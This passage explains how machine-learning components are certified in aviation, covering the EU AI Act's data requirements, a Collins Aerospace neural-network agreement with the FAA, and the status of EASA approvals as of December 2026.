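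The EU AI Act requires the datasets of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. This requirement applies to aircraft only indirectly, through EU aviation rules that have to take it into account.

### Approvals by December 2026

The clearest published agreement with an authority is between Collins Aerospace and the American FAA. Collins developed a function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. It chose this function for its low criticality, DAL D. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The two sides agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an *issue paper*, a document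 the FAA uses to settle new questions in a project. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project demonstrates that machine learning can be certified under existing processes. The issue paper supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because it settles only what evidence would be acceptable, and the equipment still needs its own approval.

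EASA has received formal applications from several aircraft and equipment manufacturers and handles them through special conditions and project-specific documents based on its concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. As of early December 2026, no approval of an airborne learned component based on such an argument appears to be public, but one may exist because project documents are often confidential. In Cologne in September 2026, companies were still demonstrating AI systems for the cockpit, for safety and for certification work (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

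The Collins agreement is a limited precedent for the runway detector. The Collins network replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can run that algorithm on any valid input and compare the two outputs. For a camera image, they can compare the detector's output only with labels assigned by people or computed from geometry.
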